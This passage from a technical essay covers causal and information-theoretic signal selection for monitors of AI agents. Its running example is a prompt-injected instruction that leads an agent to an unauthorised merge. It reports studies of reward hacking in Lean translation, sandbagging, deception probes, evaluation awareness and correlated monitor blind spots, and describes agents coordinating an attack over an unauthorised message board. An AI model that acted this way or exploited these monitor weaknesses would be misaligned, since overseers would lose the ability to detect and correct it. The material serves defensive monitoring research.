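| Agent says it has approval | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Number of approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A–D |
| Which request has approval | 12 | 12 | 13 | none | A–C, A–D |
| Change since the last approval | no | yes | no | no | A–B |
| Current code matches an approved version | yes | no | no | no | all three |

The smallest sufficient set is the code comparison alone. But if the comparison takes five seconds and each of the other checks takes a tenth of a second, the team may prefer two signals, the approved request and any later change. Alglave and Cousot consider only the number of signals. The team can instead remove any signal that would arrive too late, give each remaining signal a weight, such as its running time, and look for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every pair.

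Sometimes no set of signals the team can practically collect covers every pair. If the team has neither the code comparison nor the record of later changes, A and B look identical. The safe rule is then to allow a merge only if it should be allowed in every situation that matches the signals. Under this rule, the monitor refuses in A as well as B, which blocks a legitimate merge. It also can't give "the code changed after approval" as its reason, because that would be false in A.

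Alglave and Cousot give the example of an app for renewing a passport. The app checks a draft form, and the user then edits the form without the app recording the change. The service that checked the draft returns the same observation before and after the edit, so only a service that detects edits can distinguish the two cases.

Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This is true even if every signal has only two values and there is only one "refuse" situation. The difficulty should rarely matter for a monitor with 20 candidate signals, because a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible sets. A more serious risk is that the team leaves a situation off its list. If the team is unsure about a situation, it should include it, since a longer list can only make the safe rule refuse more often.

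### Growing and shrinking a set

When the target is probabilistic, tests of conditional independence replace the comparison of pairs. Suppose S1 is present when the agent has asked the server whether it can merge, which happens in 20% of runs. An unauthorised merge (Y) occurs in 40% of runs with S1 and 2% of runs without it. S2 is an automatic log summary meant to record the same query. It is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the merge.

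S2 is present in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of runs. The risk in those runs is

(0.18 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.02) / 0.26 = 28.3%,

and in the others it is

(0.02 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.02) / 0.74 = 3.0%.

S2 adds nothing once the monitor has S1, even though the risk is about nine times as high when S2 is present. If the agent made the query, the risk is 40% whether or not the summary recorded it, and if the agent didn't, the risk is 2% either way. The mutual information with Y is 0.149 bits for S1 and 0.088 bits for S2, but I(S2; Y | S1) = 0.

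Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based Feature Selection*, review algorithms that find a Markov boundary by making such comparisons automatically. The basic one is called grow-and-shrink:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. To grow the set, take a signal outside it and test whether the signal is independent of Y given the set. If it is not, add it. Continue until no remaining signal qualifies.
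3. To shrink the set, take a signal inside it and test whether the signal is independent of Y given the others. If it is, remove it. Continue until no more signals can go.

Suppose the search tries S2 first. It adds S2, because the risks of 28.3% and 3.0% differ. It then tests S1 given S2 and adds S1 too. In the shrinking phase, it tests S2 given S1, finds no difference in risk and removes S2. It keeps S1, because S1 and Y are clearly dependent. If the tests make no errors, and the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold, the result is the Markov boundary among the candidates.

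The order in which signals are added matters when data are limited. Grow-and-shrink adds them in an arbitrary order, so it can collect many signals like S2 before it starts to remove any. A later algorithm, IAMB (incremental association Markov boundary), always adds the signal with the strongest remaining association with Y. In the example, it would start with S1, and S2 would never enter the set.

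A smaller set makes the tests more reliable because each test compares cases that agree on every signal already in the set. With two-valued signals, testing one candidate against Y given k others uses a table with 2^(k+2) cells. A common rule is to have an average of at least five cases per cell. With 1,000 reviews, the team can condition on at most five signals. Conditioning on ten would take 20,480 reviews. Other algorithms condition only on small subsets of the chosen signals, which takes fewer cases but many more tests.

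### A signal that is useless alone

The opposite mistake is to drop a signal because it says nothing about the target by itself. Suppose 10% of reviews end in an unauthorised merge, and that half of all reviews involve a long context, meaning that the agent has read a lot of text. Long contexts are equally common in good and bad reviews, so context length alone is useless. But a long context also tends to raise the probe score. The probe gives a high score in these proportions of reviews:

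| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised merge follows | 80% | 90% |
| No unauthorised merge | 5% | 40% |

A monitor that uses only the probe score would estimate the risk after a high score at 29.6%. If it also used context length, it would estimate the risk after a high score at 64% in a short context and 20% in a long one. The probe score alone provides 0.112 bits of information about the merge, and the two signals together provide 0.143 bits. Context length plays the same role here as allergy in the lung cancer example.

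Simple ranking methods get one or both of these examples wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a method that ranks signals by their individual mutual information with the target and keeps the top few, which would keep S2 alongside S1 and drop context length. Another method subtracts a penalty for overlap with signals already in the set. This helps with S2, but it would penalise context length for being related to the probe score, even though that relation makes it useful. A third method, joint mutual information, measures what a signal contributes in combination with others, so it can detect the value of context length.

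Grow-and-shrink finds context length if it tests that signal again after adding the probe score. FBED, a faster variant of IAMB, discards any signal that looks independent of the target at the current step. It would discard context length immediately and recover it only if the team allowed another pass over the discarded signals.

### Adding cost and delay

A blanket search ignores what each signal costs to read, so the set it returns may not be the best one to run. Suppose a missed merge costs the team $100, and each alarm costs $20 of an engineer's time but prevents the merge, so the monitor should raise an alarm when the risk is above 20%. Reading S1 costs $2.50 per review and reading S2 costs $0.10. The expected costs per review are as follows:

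| Signals read | Alarms | Missed merges | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $9.60 | $0.00 | $9.60 |
| S1 | $4.00 | $1.60 | $2.50 | $8.10 |
| S2 | $5.20 | $2.24 | $0.10 | $7.54 |
| Both, every time | $4.00 | $1.60 | $2.60 | $8.20 |
| S2, then S1 only if S2 is present | $3.60 | $2.40 | $0.75 | $6.75 |

The blanket search would choose S1, but S2 is better value at these prices. The best option is to read S2 in every review and pay for S1 only in the 26% where S2 is present. A signal that adds no information can therefore still be worth keeping as a cheap first check.

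The same arrangement reduces delay. If S1 takes three seconds to read and S2 is immediate, reading S1 every time delays each review by three seconds, while the two-step version adds about 0.8 seconds on average. The team can put a price on that delay and add it to the reading cost. Before the search begins, the team should exclude any signal that arrives after the decision. Otherwise, the search may keep that signal and drop an earlier one that contains the same information.

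These totals depend on the prices. If S1 cost as little as S2, reading S1 every time would be best.

### How much reasoning text can add

A team can also ask how much a signal could improve the monitor at most. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* gives a limit for reasoning text. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning text and δ the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor receives Z as well as X. Accuracy here is the share of yes-or-no verdicts that are correct. Then

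0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

The proof starts with a single prompt x and text z. The best guess is correct with probability max Pr(y | x, z) if the monitor has the text, and max Pr(y | x) if it does not. The difference between these two maximums is at most

Σ |Pr(y | x, z) − Pr(y | x)|,

summed over the possible values of y. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this sum to √(2 · KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of KL over all prompts and texts is I(Y; Z | X). Because the square root is a concave function, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

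The bound can be very loose for rare harms. For example, if S1 is the text and every review has the same prompt, S1 provides 0.149 bits (0.103 nats), so the bound allows accuracy to rise by up to 45 percentage points. The actual gain is zero, because an unauthorised merge is less likely than not even when S1 is present. The best yes-or-no guess is therefore always "no merge", which is right 90.4% of the time with or without S1. Yet S1 reduced the combined cost of alarms and missed merges from $9.60 to $5.60. The bound is therefore mainly useful for ruling a signal out. If the text provides only 0.0005 nats, for example, it can't raise accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

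A real monitor will do worse than the best possible one, and the same work divides the shortfall into two parts. An ideal monitor considers each output o that the agent might produce after writing Z, judges each one and averages the results:

Pr(Y | X, Z) = Σ Pr(o | X, Z) · Pr(Y | X, o).

The information gap is the error in the first factor, the monitor's expectation of what the agent will do. The elicitation error is the error in the second, its judgement of whether that output would count as harmful. Each is an average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the monitor's own, and the loss of accuracy is at most

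√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error)).

Suppose the agent writes that it will "close this out the usual way", which means merging. If the monitor fails to predict the merge, it has an information gap. If it predicts the merge but accepts the agent's claim that the team's rules allow it, it has an elicitation error.

A team can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the agent better, or by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the gap, which could help if the agent writes in a private code. A team can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, more computing power for each verdict or better instructions. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. They cite monitors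 that were distracted by misleading justifications or followed instructions in the text they were checking.

One of their experiments shows that a monitor can fail even when the text it reads remains informative about the output. They trained Gemma 4 12B to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and rewarded it whenever the result compiled. The training put no direct pressure on the reasoning. The model learned to cheat by writing statements that compiled but did not match the original. The cheating rate rose from 6% to 83%, while the accuracy of a monitor that read the reasoning fell from 73% to 17%, about what a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored by then. Yet the estimated information between the reasoning and the output hardly changed, from 0.031 to 0.025.

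### Choosing components of a probe

Selection can also happen within a single signal, to make a probe less dependent on accidental features of its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests whether a deception probe works better in new settings if it uses only a few directions in the activations.

The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B as it played roles that involved deception, then tested them on two situations involving insider trading and on sandbagging. They used principal component analysis on the training data to reduce the activations from one layer to 100 components. A greedy search began with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC in the new setting, stopping when the improvement was 0.001 or less. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data.

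On average, the search kept 15 components for the first insider trading test (labelled "Report"), 8 for the second ("Confirm") and 14 for sandbagging. Two of the tests left a lot of room for improvement:

| AUROC | Insider trading, Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Probe on greedily chosen components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |
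| Probe on components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

With about 15 components, a probe trained only on role-playing nearly matched one trained on the new setting. The third test showed little, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and choosing the components with the most variation worked as well as the search.

The greedy result is an upper limit on what a team could expect. Yoo and Skapars evaluated each probe on examples they had kept out of the search, but the search still used labelled examples from the new setting, which a team facing a new kind of deception would not have.

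They also tried choosing components without such labels. For each component, they showed a language model the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 components that twice received the highest rating the model gave closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy one on the insider trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

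Ranking components by their weight in the original probe did not help, because the most heavily weighted components transferred badly. Stable blankets address a similar problem. But the experiment covered one model, one layer and one source of training data, and it did not test whether the chosen components cause deceptive behaviour.

### Rare harms and the limits of independence tests

All these methods need examples of the harm, and a well-behaved agent provides few. In 1,000 reviews from the S1 and S2 example, only 20 have S1 present and S2 absent, and about 8 of those (40%) involve an unauthorised merge. The team has to compare that rate with the rate in the 180 reviews where both signals are present. The standard error for a rate based on 20 reviews is about 11 percentage points, so the team could easily miss a real difference between 40% and 25%. If all the risks were a hundred times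 lower, the team would need about 12,500 reviews to expect even one unauthorised merge with S1 present and S2 absent.

The rule of five cases per cell doesn't solve this problem, because it counts harmful and harmless cases together. The rule requires 20,480 reviews for conditioning on ten signals. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 reviews, the team would have about 20 harmful cases spread over 2,048 cells.

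A blanket search treats variables as independent when it fails to detect dependence between them, so with few harmful cases it tends to drop signals that matter. It can also keep useless ones. If a team tests 100 signals unrelated to the target, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about five will pass.

The team can reduce labelling by keeping every known harmful case and only a random sample of the harmless ones. If S is independent of Y given the other signals, it remains so in the reduced data, because the sampling depends only on Y. The team must correct the estimated risks, since harm is more common in the sample than in the full data. This sampling doesn't add any harmful cases. The team can add some by planting instructions in test reviews, but these may differ from real cases.

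Conditional independence tests have a limit that even unlimited harmful cases would not remove. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this limit applies whenever Z is continuous. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which S and Y are independent given Z, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence of any form, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and declaring dependence at random 5% of the time.

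A continuous value, such as an exact probe score, never repeats across reviews, so the team can't directly compare merges with and without S at a fixed score. An apparent link between S and the merge could come from a very fine pattern in how both depend on the score.

If Z takes only a few values, the theorem doesn't apply, because the team can run an ordinary independence test within each value. The searches above with two-valued signals therefore avoid the problem. A team could also divide the probe score into bands, but then it is answering a different question. A signal might appear to add information only because it contains detail about the score that the bands removed.

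The alternative is to assume something about the data. Shah and Peters propose predicting S and Y separately from Z, then checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test is valid in large samples under mild conditions if both predictions are accurate enough. A team can judge that accuracy more easily than it can judge the full joint distribution. But the test can miss some kinds of dependence. For example, if S raises the risk at high probe scores and lowers it at low ones, the correlations may cancel.

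*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem doesn't explain why popular tests fail so often on real data. In the widely used kernel-based test they studied, false positives come largely from errors in estimating how the variables depend on Z. The test also needs a suitable measure of similarity between values of Z to detect real dependence, but choosing one tends to increase false positives. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a newer version for data that arrive over time, which can limit false positives over a fixed period if its estimates are accurate enough.

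Given these limits, a team should treat the output of a blanket search as a proposal to test. It can train one monitor on the chosen signals and another on those signals plus one that the search dropped. It can then compare the two at the false-alarm rate it intends to use, on reviews held out from both selection and training. If the second monitor is clearly better, the dropped signal belongs in the set. If it isn't, the signal may still contain information that this kind of monitor can't extract, or there may be too few harmful cases to show a difference.

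## How hidden common causes make a chosen set insufficient

A search through past cases can only compare signals that the team recorded. In the pull-request example, the team never recorded the file with the hidden instruction, so no test in the search involves it. The search can therefore return a set of signals that misses much of the risk, even if every test gives the right answer.

### A set that passes every test

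Suppose the hidden instruction, H, is present in 10% of runs. The monitor has a signal, S, that fires in 80% of runs with the instruction and 10% of runs without it. The unauthorised merge, Y, occurs in 50% of runs with the instruction and 1% of the others. S and Y are independent given H, so S is only a symptom of the instruction and has no effect on the merge. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

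| | Runs | Unauthorised merges |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, S fires | 80 | 40 |
| Instruction, S silent | 20 | 10 |
| No instruction, S fires | 90 | 0.9 |
| No instruction, S silent | 810 | 8.1 |

The team can see whether S fired and whether a merge followed, but not which runs had the instruction. In its records, the risk of a merge is 24.1% when S fires (40.9 merges in 170 runs) and 2.2% when S is silent (18.1 in 830).

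If every other signal on record is a noisy copy of S, like the log summary in the earlier example, none of them adds anything once the monitor has S. A blanket search then correctly returns S alone, and S is sufficient among the candidates. It is not fully sufficient, because the 2.2% risk after silence is an average over 810 runs with a risk of 1% and 20 runs with a risk of 50%. Those 20 runs account for more than half of the merges that follow silence. S provides 0.062 bits of information about the merge, and knowing H too would add 0.088. Young's experiment included possible cases of this kind, in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it anywhere.

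The 2.2% also depends on how common the instruction is. If outsiders start planting more instructions and H rises to 40% of runs, the risk in a silent run becomes

(0.4 × 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.01) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 7.3%.

S fires at the same rate as before in runs with the instruction, and at the same rate as before in runs without it. A team that checked only the share of bad merges preceded by an alarm would see an improvement, from 69% to 78%, because more of those merges now come from runs with the instruction, where S fires more often.

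Acting on the signal can also mislead the team. Suppose S is a suspicious phrase in the reasoning text, and the developer trains the agent to stop writing it without changing anything else. The overall risk stays at 5.9%, because the phrase never caused merges. But S is now absent from every run, so the risk in a run without it rises from 2.2% to 5.9%.

### How hidden variables enlarge the blanket

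If the team could measure H in this example, H alone would be the Markov boundary of the merge, and no other signal would add information about it. Without H, each separate symptom of the instruction can add information. Suppose a second signal, T, has the same rates as S, and its errors are unrelated to those of S once H is known. When S is silent, the risk is 9.1% if T fires and 1.3% if T is silent too. T therefore belongs in the Markov blanket of a monitor that lacks H.

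A maximal ancestral graph extends this reasoning to larger systems. It shows only the measured variables and uses different types of edge to represent the effects of hidden ones. An arrow A → B means that A influences B, possibly through hidden variables. A double-headed arrow A ↔ B means that A and B share a hidden common cause and neither influences the other. The graph is "maximal" because any two variables without an edge between them are independent given some set of the other measured variables.

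The blanket rule for these graphs uses the target's district, which is every variable one can reach from the target by following only double-headed arrows. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, the blanket contains:

- the variables that the rule for ordinary causal graphs would include;
- the district of the target and the districts of its direct effects;
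- the direct causes of every variable in those districts.

If a selection process has filtered the data, the set also includes the variables joined to the target by an undirected edge. Without selection, the rule matches the one in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*. The resulting set is provably a Markov boundary among the measured variables.

Removing H from the pull-request graph leaves the edges Probe ↔ Y and Probe ↔ Reasoning, where Y is the merge. Reasoning and the merge also share H as a cause, but Reasoning influences the merge too, so the graph shows only the arrow Reasoning → Y. The merge's district therefore includes Probe, and the blanket becomes Task, Reasoning, Calls and Probe. If context length affects the probe score, it also joins the blanket, because it is a direct cause of a variable in the district.

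Hidden causes can also form a chain. Suppose an unrecorded formatting quirk raises both the probe score and the score of a separate text classifier. By itself, the classifier's score gives no information about the merge. But when both scores are high, the quirk becomes a more likely explanation for the probe's result, and the merge becomes less likely. The classifier belongs in the blanket because a chain of two double-headed arrows connects it to the merge.

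Li and colleagues also prove that, under faithfulness, a signal is in the blanket exactly when the target still depends on it given all the other measured variables. A search therefore needs only one test per signal, but each test needs a lot of data because it conditions on all the other measured variables. The guarantee covers only measured variables, even if the search is complete. When S and T are both silent, about one run in 183 still contains the instruction, and the risk in such a run remains 50%.

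### Why records alone cannot rule out a hidden cause

*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible explanations for a correlation between two variables: one influences the other, they share a hidden common cause, or the data include only cases selected in a way that depends on both.

The records in the worked example can't show whether S causes merges. Suppose a second system has no hidden instruction, and S does cause merges. S fires in 17% of runs, and the risk of a merge is 24.1% when it fires and 2.2% when it doesn't. This system's records would have the same frequencies as the original's, so we couldn't use them to tell the two systems apart, however many runs we recorded. But suppressing S would reduce the risk to 2.2% in the second system and leave it at 5.9% in the original.

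The same construction works for any two variables S and Y, because an unseen variable that S merely copies could have produced any relation between them.

If faithfulness holds and more variables are measured, the pattern of independences can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause for a particular pair. In general, though, the data identify only a class of ancestral graphs that imply the same independences. Where those graphs differ at one end of an edge, the usual summary marks that end with a circle to show that it is unresolved.

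Full sufficiency is even harder to establish, because a hidden variable may influence the target without affecting any signal. Its effect would look like chance in the records. If the signals don't perfectly predict the merge, some unrecorded fact might explain the remaining variation, and a team can rule that out only by knowing how the system works.

Selecting which runs to study can create a false link between two events even without a hidden common cause. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 10% of runs, a software build independently breaks in 10%, and engineers investigate only runs with at least one of these problems. Among investigated runs, the build broke in 10% of those with an alarm and in all of those without one. Searching only the investigation records would therefore make alarms look like a predictor of working builds.

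An experiment that sets S and observes Y can separate the two systems above, because Y responds in only one of them. But Carey and colleagues prove that some structures cannot be told apart even if the experimenter can set every measured variable. For instance, no such experiment can show whether the hidden cause of two signals has a hidden cause of its own.

That difference rarely matters for monitoring, but ancestral graphs also omit a distinction that can matter. Three signals might share one hidden cause, or each pair might have its own. A single shared cause can make the three signals fail together in any pattern, while three pairwise causes can produce only some patterns. The ancestral graph shows three double-headed arrows in both cases, so a team can't use it to determine whether one instruction could suppress all three signals.

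### When a hidden cause does no harm

A hidden common cause H makes a chosen set of signals insufficient only if H still carries information about the target Y once the signals are known. If the signals block every path from H to Y, H carries none. These results therefore don't imply that every chosen set must fail, even if some hidden common cause always exists. For a language-model agent, one plausibly always does, since no team records everything that influences its agents.

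Suppose S is now the agent's request for permission to merge, and the instruction can lead to a merge only by making that request more likely. The risk is 24.1% after a request and 2.2% without one, whether or not the instruction is present. H is still hidden and still influences both S and Y, but S is now fully sufficient if no other unmeasured fact affects the merge.

| | S is a symptom of H | H acts only through S |
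|---|---|---|
| Risk when S is silent | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Risk when S is silent and H is present | 50% | 2.2% |
| Risk when S is silent, if H rises to 40% of runs | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Overall risk after suppressing S | 5.9% | 2.2% |

A designer can sometimes create the situation in the right-hand column by having the monitor hold each merge call until it has checked it, as in the earlier example. But if the monitor must warn before the model produces the call, the path from H stays open.

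A signal can also make H harmless by identifying it exactly. If S fired in every run with the instruction and in no others, knowing H would add nothing to knowing S, even though the instruction influences the merge directly. In principle, an activation that determines the whole prompt identifies any hidden cause in the prompt, although a probe may be unable to extract it.

Even when a path stays open, the loss may be small. The conditional mutual information I(H; Y | S) measures this loss, which is 0.088 bits in the left-hand column and zero in the right-hand one. A team might reasonably accept a hidden cause that leaves 0.001 bits and spend its money elsewhere, but it can't compute this number from records that don't contain H. It can judge the loss more confidently for permissions, where the software forces every influence through a call the monitor can read, than for intentions, where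 nobody knows all the paths.

### Prompts and styles that probes learn instead of deception

A hidden common cause can enter through a probe's training data. Suppose every deceptive example has a certain tag or system prompt and no honest example does. The tag or prompt affects the model's activations and also determines the label, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting it. In deployment, that tag or prompt may be absent or have nothing to do with deception.

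In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained the probes to tell apart honest and deliberately false answers to factual questions, with a system prompt specifying which kind the model should give. On ordinary test data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the models also had to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or an academic, the average AUROC of the largest model's probe fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

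The models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples may contain no lie. For the largest model, the probe separated these examples from honest ones almost as well as it separated successful lies (0.998 compared with 1.000). The probe was therefore detecting the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention the prompt created, rather than the false answer. A monitor that used such a probe to detect false statements would raise many false alarms.

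With four of the styles added to its training data, the largest model's probe averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the weakness. But the new probe also read a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so most of the recovery from 0.485 came with the change of layer. The extra examples also used the same kind of deceptive prompt, so they could not separate deception from the prompt.

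The instructions used to build a probe's training pairs affect its performance more than most of the designer's other choices. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on pairs in which the same factual statement followed an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%.

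Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Less encouragingly, it could also mean that each probe learns whatever is specific to its own instructions. The standard pair of instructions ("Pretend you are an honest person…" and its opposite) gave an AUROC of 0.374 on a test where models under pressure contradict facts they know. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best pair for each test after seeing the results.

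A score as low as 0.374 may seem to mean that a lying model hides the truth even in its activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that training data can produce the same result when the truth is still there. In his game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot learn whether its label means "the true bit" or "the answer the task calls for", because the two are always equal. With rivals they are always opposite, so

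AUROC for the true bit = 1 − AUROC for the expected answer.

Jayabahu tested a Gemma 2 9B model that had been rewarded in training for lying to rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the bit was still readable. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones from conversations with rivals. The prompt also stated the bit openly, so the result may not extend to facts a model has to work out.

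The listener's identity causes the trouble here because it never changed in the ally-only training data, and in use it reversed what the score meant. More testing on allies would not have helped. In a related experiment on an instructed Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

### Awareness of being evaluated

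An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual during it. This recognition could affect the agent's reasoning text, its activations and its decision to merge, but the monitor has no direct record of the recognition.

Suppose a team plants instructions in test reviews to collect examples of the harm. The agent recognises 80% of the tests and makes an unauthorised merge in 5% of those and in 50% of the others. The measured risk is 14%, but the risk in real reviews, which the agent doesn't mistake for tests, is 50%. The monitor can also learn a false rule. If the agent writes cautiously whenever it takes a review for a test, cautious writing will predict good behaviour in the test data but may not predict it in real reviews.

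Some evidence supports the individual parts of this account. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from ordinary use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with an upper bound of about 0.92 for humans. This doesn't show that models act on the difference. The paper also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and then suppressed the behaviour by removing one direction from its activations. This evidence is causal, but it comes from a model trained to have that behaviour.

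Devbunova's experiment gives a reason to be cautious about measuring the recognition with a probe and using it as another signal. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. She trained one this way on Llama 3.1 8B, after matching the lengths of the texts, and then varied format and purpose separately.

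| Share classified as "evaluation" | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark form | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the rigid format, had almost no effect on it. Training on all four groups corrected most of the errors, but the test items came from the same four groups, so the second probe may have learned to recognise those particular sources. The conversational "test items" were also stand-ins taken from a dataset of dialogues.

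Neither probe classified any prompts from two collections of harmful requests as evaluation, although Devbunova reports that earlier probes by Nguyen and colleagues consistently classified safety benchmarks that way. Because results depend so much on training data, a probe for evaluation awareness may not block the intended path. There is also little direct evidence that evaluation awareness changes both a monitor's signal and the rate of harm in an ordinary agent, so it is a plausible hidden common cause but not an established one.

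### Monitors that miss the same runs

A common response to an imperfect monitor is to add another. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful runs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same run only 4% of the time. Now suppose that both always miss the same 15% of harmful runs, perhaps because the hidden instruction falsely says that a maintainer has approved the merge. In the other 85%, each misses 5.9% of runs, independently. Together they miss

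0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 15.3%.

The second monitor lowers the miss rate by less than five percentage points. A third with the same weakness would lower it by only another 0.3 points, to 15.0%.

If two monitors each miss 20%, their joint miss rate is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their misses. In this example, the correlation is 0.71. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five language models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. Correlations of that size between the two monitors' misses would give a joint miss rate of 10% to 14%. However, calculation is a different task from monitoring, and some of the correlation must come from problems that are hard for any model.

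Shared training is one likely reason for shared misses, because it can make two models respond to a kind of case in the same way. The hidden variable in the graph is the kind of case, since that varies from run to run and training doesn't. If both the agent and the monitor have learned to accept any confident claim of prior approval, a false claim that leads the agent to merge also keeps the monitor from flagging the merge. Using the agent's own model as the monitor helps the monitor predict what the agent will do next, but makes this kind of failure more likely.

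Buying the monitor from a different company only partly addresses hidden common causes, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). The same paper cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten families of benchmarks. Pairs that seemed to generate their outputs by more similar processes failed together more often, even after the researchers accounted for the models' capability and how similar their answers were in meaning.

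This problem may get worse as monitors improve. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that weak monitors made varied errors, while monitors good enough to deploy tended to agree. Choosing monitors for low correlation did not produce a group that beat the best single monitor, and the researchers recommend prompting one competent monitor well before adding a second. Better monitors might agree because they share blind spots, or because only the hardest cases are left. If those cases are hard because the monitors lack the same input, a monitor with different training won't help.

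The judge that labels the test data can also share a blind spot. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their deception probes on a large Qwen3.5 model's answers about politically censored subjects. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share the censorship, to judge which answers were deceptive, and kept only those it scored near one end of the scale. A judge with the same censorship could have labelled a false answer as truthful. A probe that correctly flagged the answer would then have been marked wrong, and a monitor with the same bias would have looked more accurate than it was.

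### Channels between agents

A monitor that checks agents one at a time can miss a cause that affects many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have the 5.9% risk from the worked example. If the instruction is present or absent independently for each agent, about 59 will make an unauthorised merge, and the number will nearly always be between 40 and 80. If all of them read the same message board, and the instruction is on it 10% of the time, the average is still 59, but the number will be about 500 when the instruction is there and about 10 when it isn't.

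This stopped being only a theoretical concern in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, according to a summary with the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

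Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The investigators sampled 30 agents' records and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample is so small, the share of all the agents with such assignments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

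The messages on the board are hidden common causes for any monitor that doesn't receive them, because they can influence both what an agent writes and what it does. This causal reading is an interpretation, since the investigators reconstructed a single incident and did not compare similar agents with and without access to the board. The agents were also taking the same test, and many believed their tasks were impossible, so some might have behaved alike without exchanging messages. The traced assignments are therefore better evidence of influence than the similar behaviour.

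A monitor that receives everything an agent has read can use a message as an ordinary signal once that agent reads it. But without access to the message board, the monitor could not warn that an agent was about to read a message that had already changed the behaviour of hundreds of other agents.

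## Testing for hidden common causes and bounding their effect

Records of past runs can't rule out a hidden common cause, so a team testing for one has to change something in the system or make an assumption about it. The strongest test is to change the suspected cause directly. This is unusually easy with a language model, because the team can rerun the same task as often as its budget allows.

### Running the same task with and without the cause

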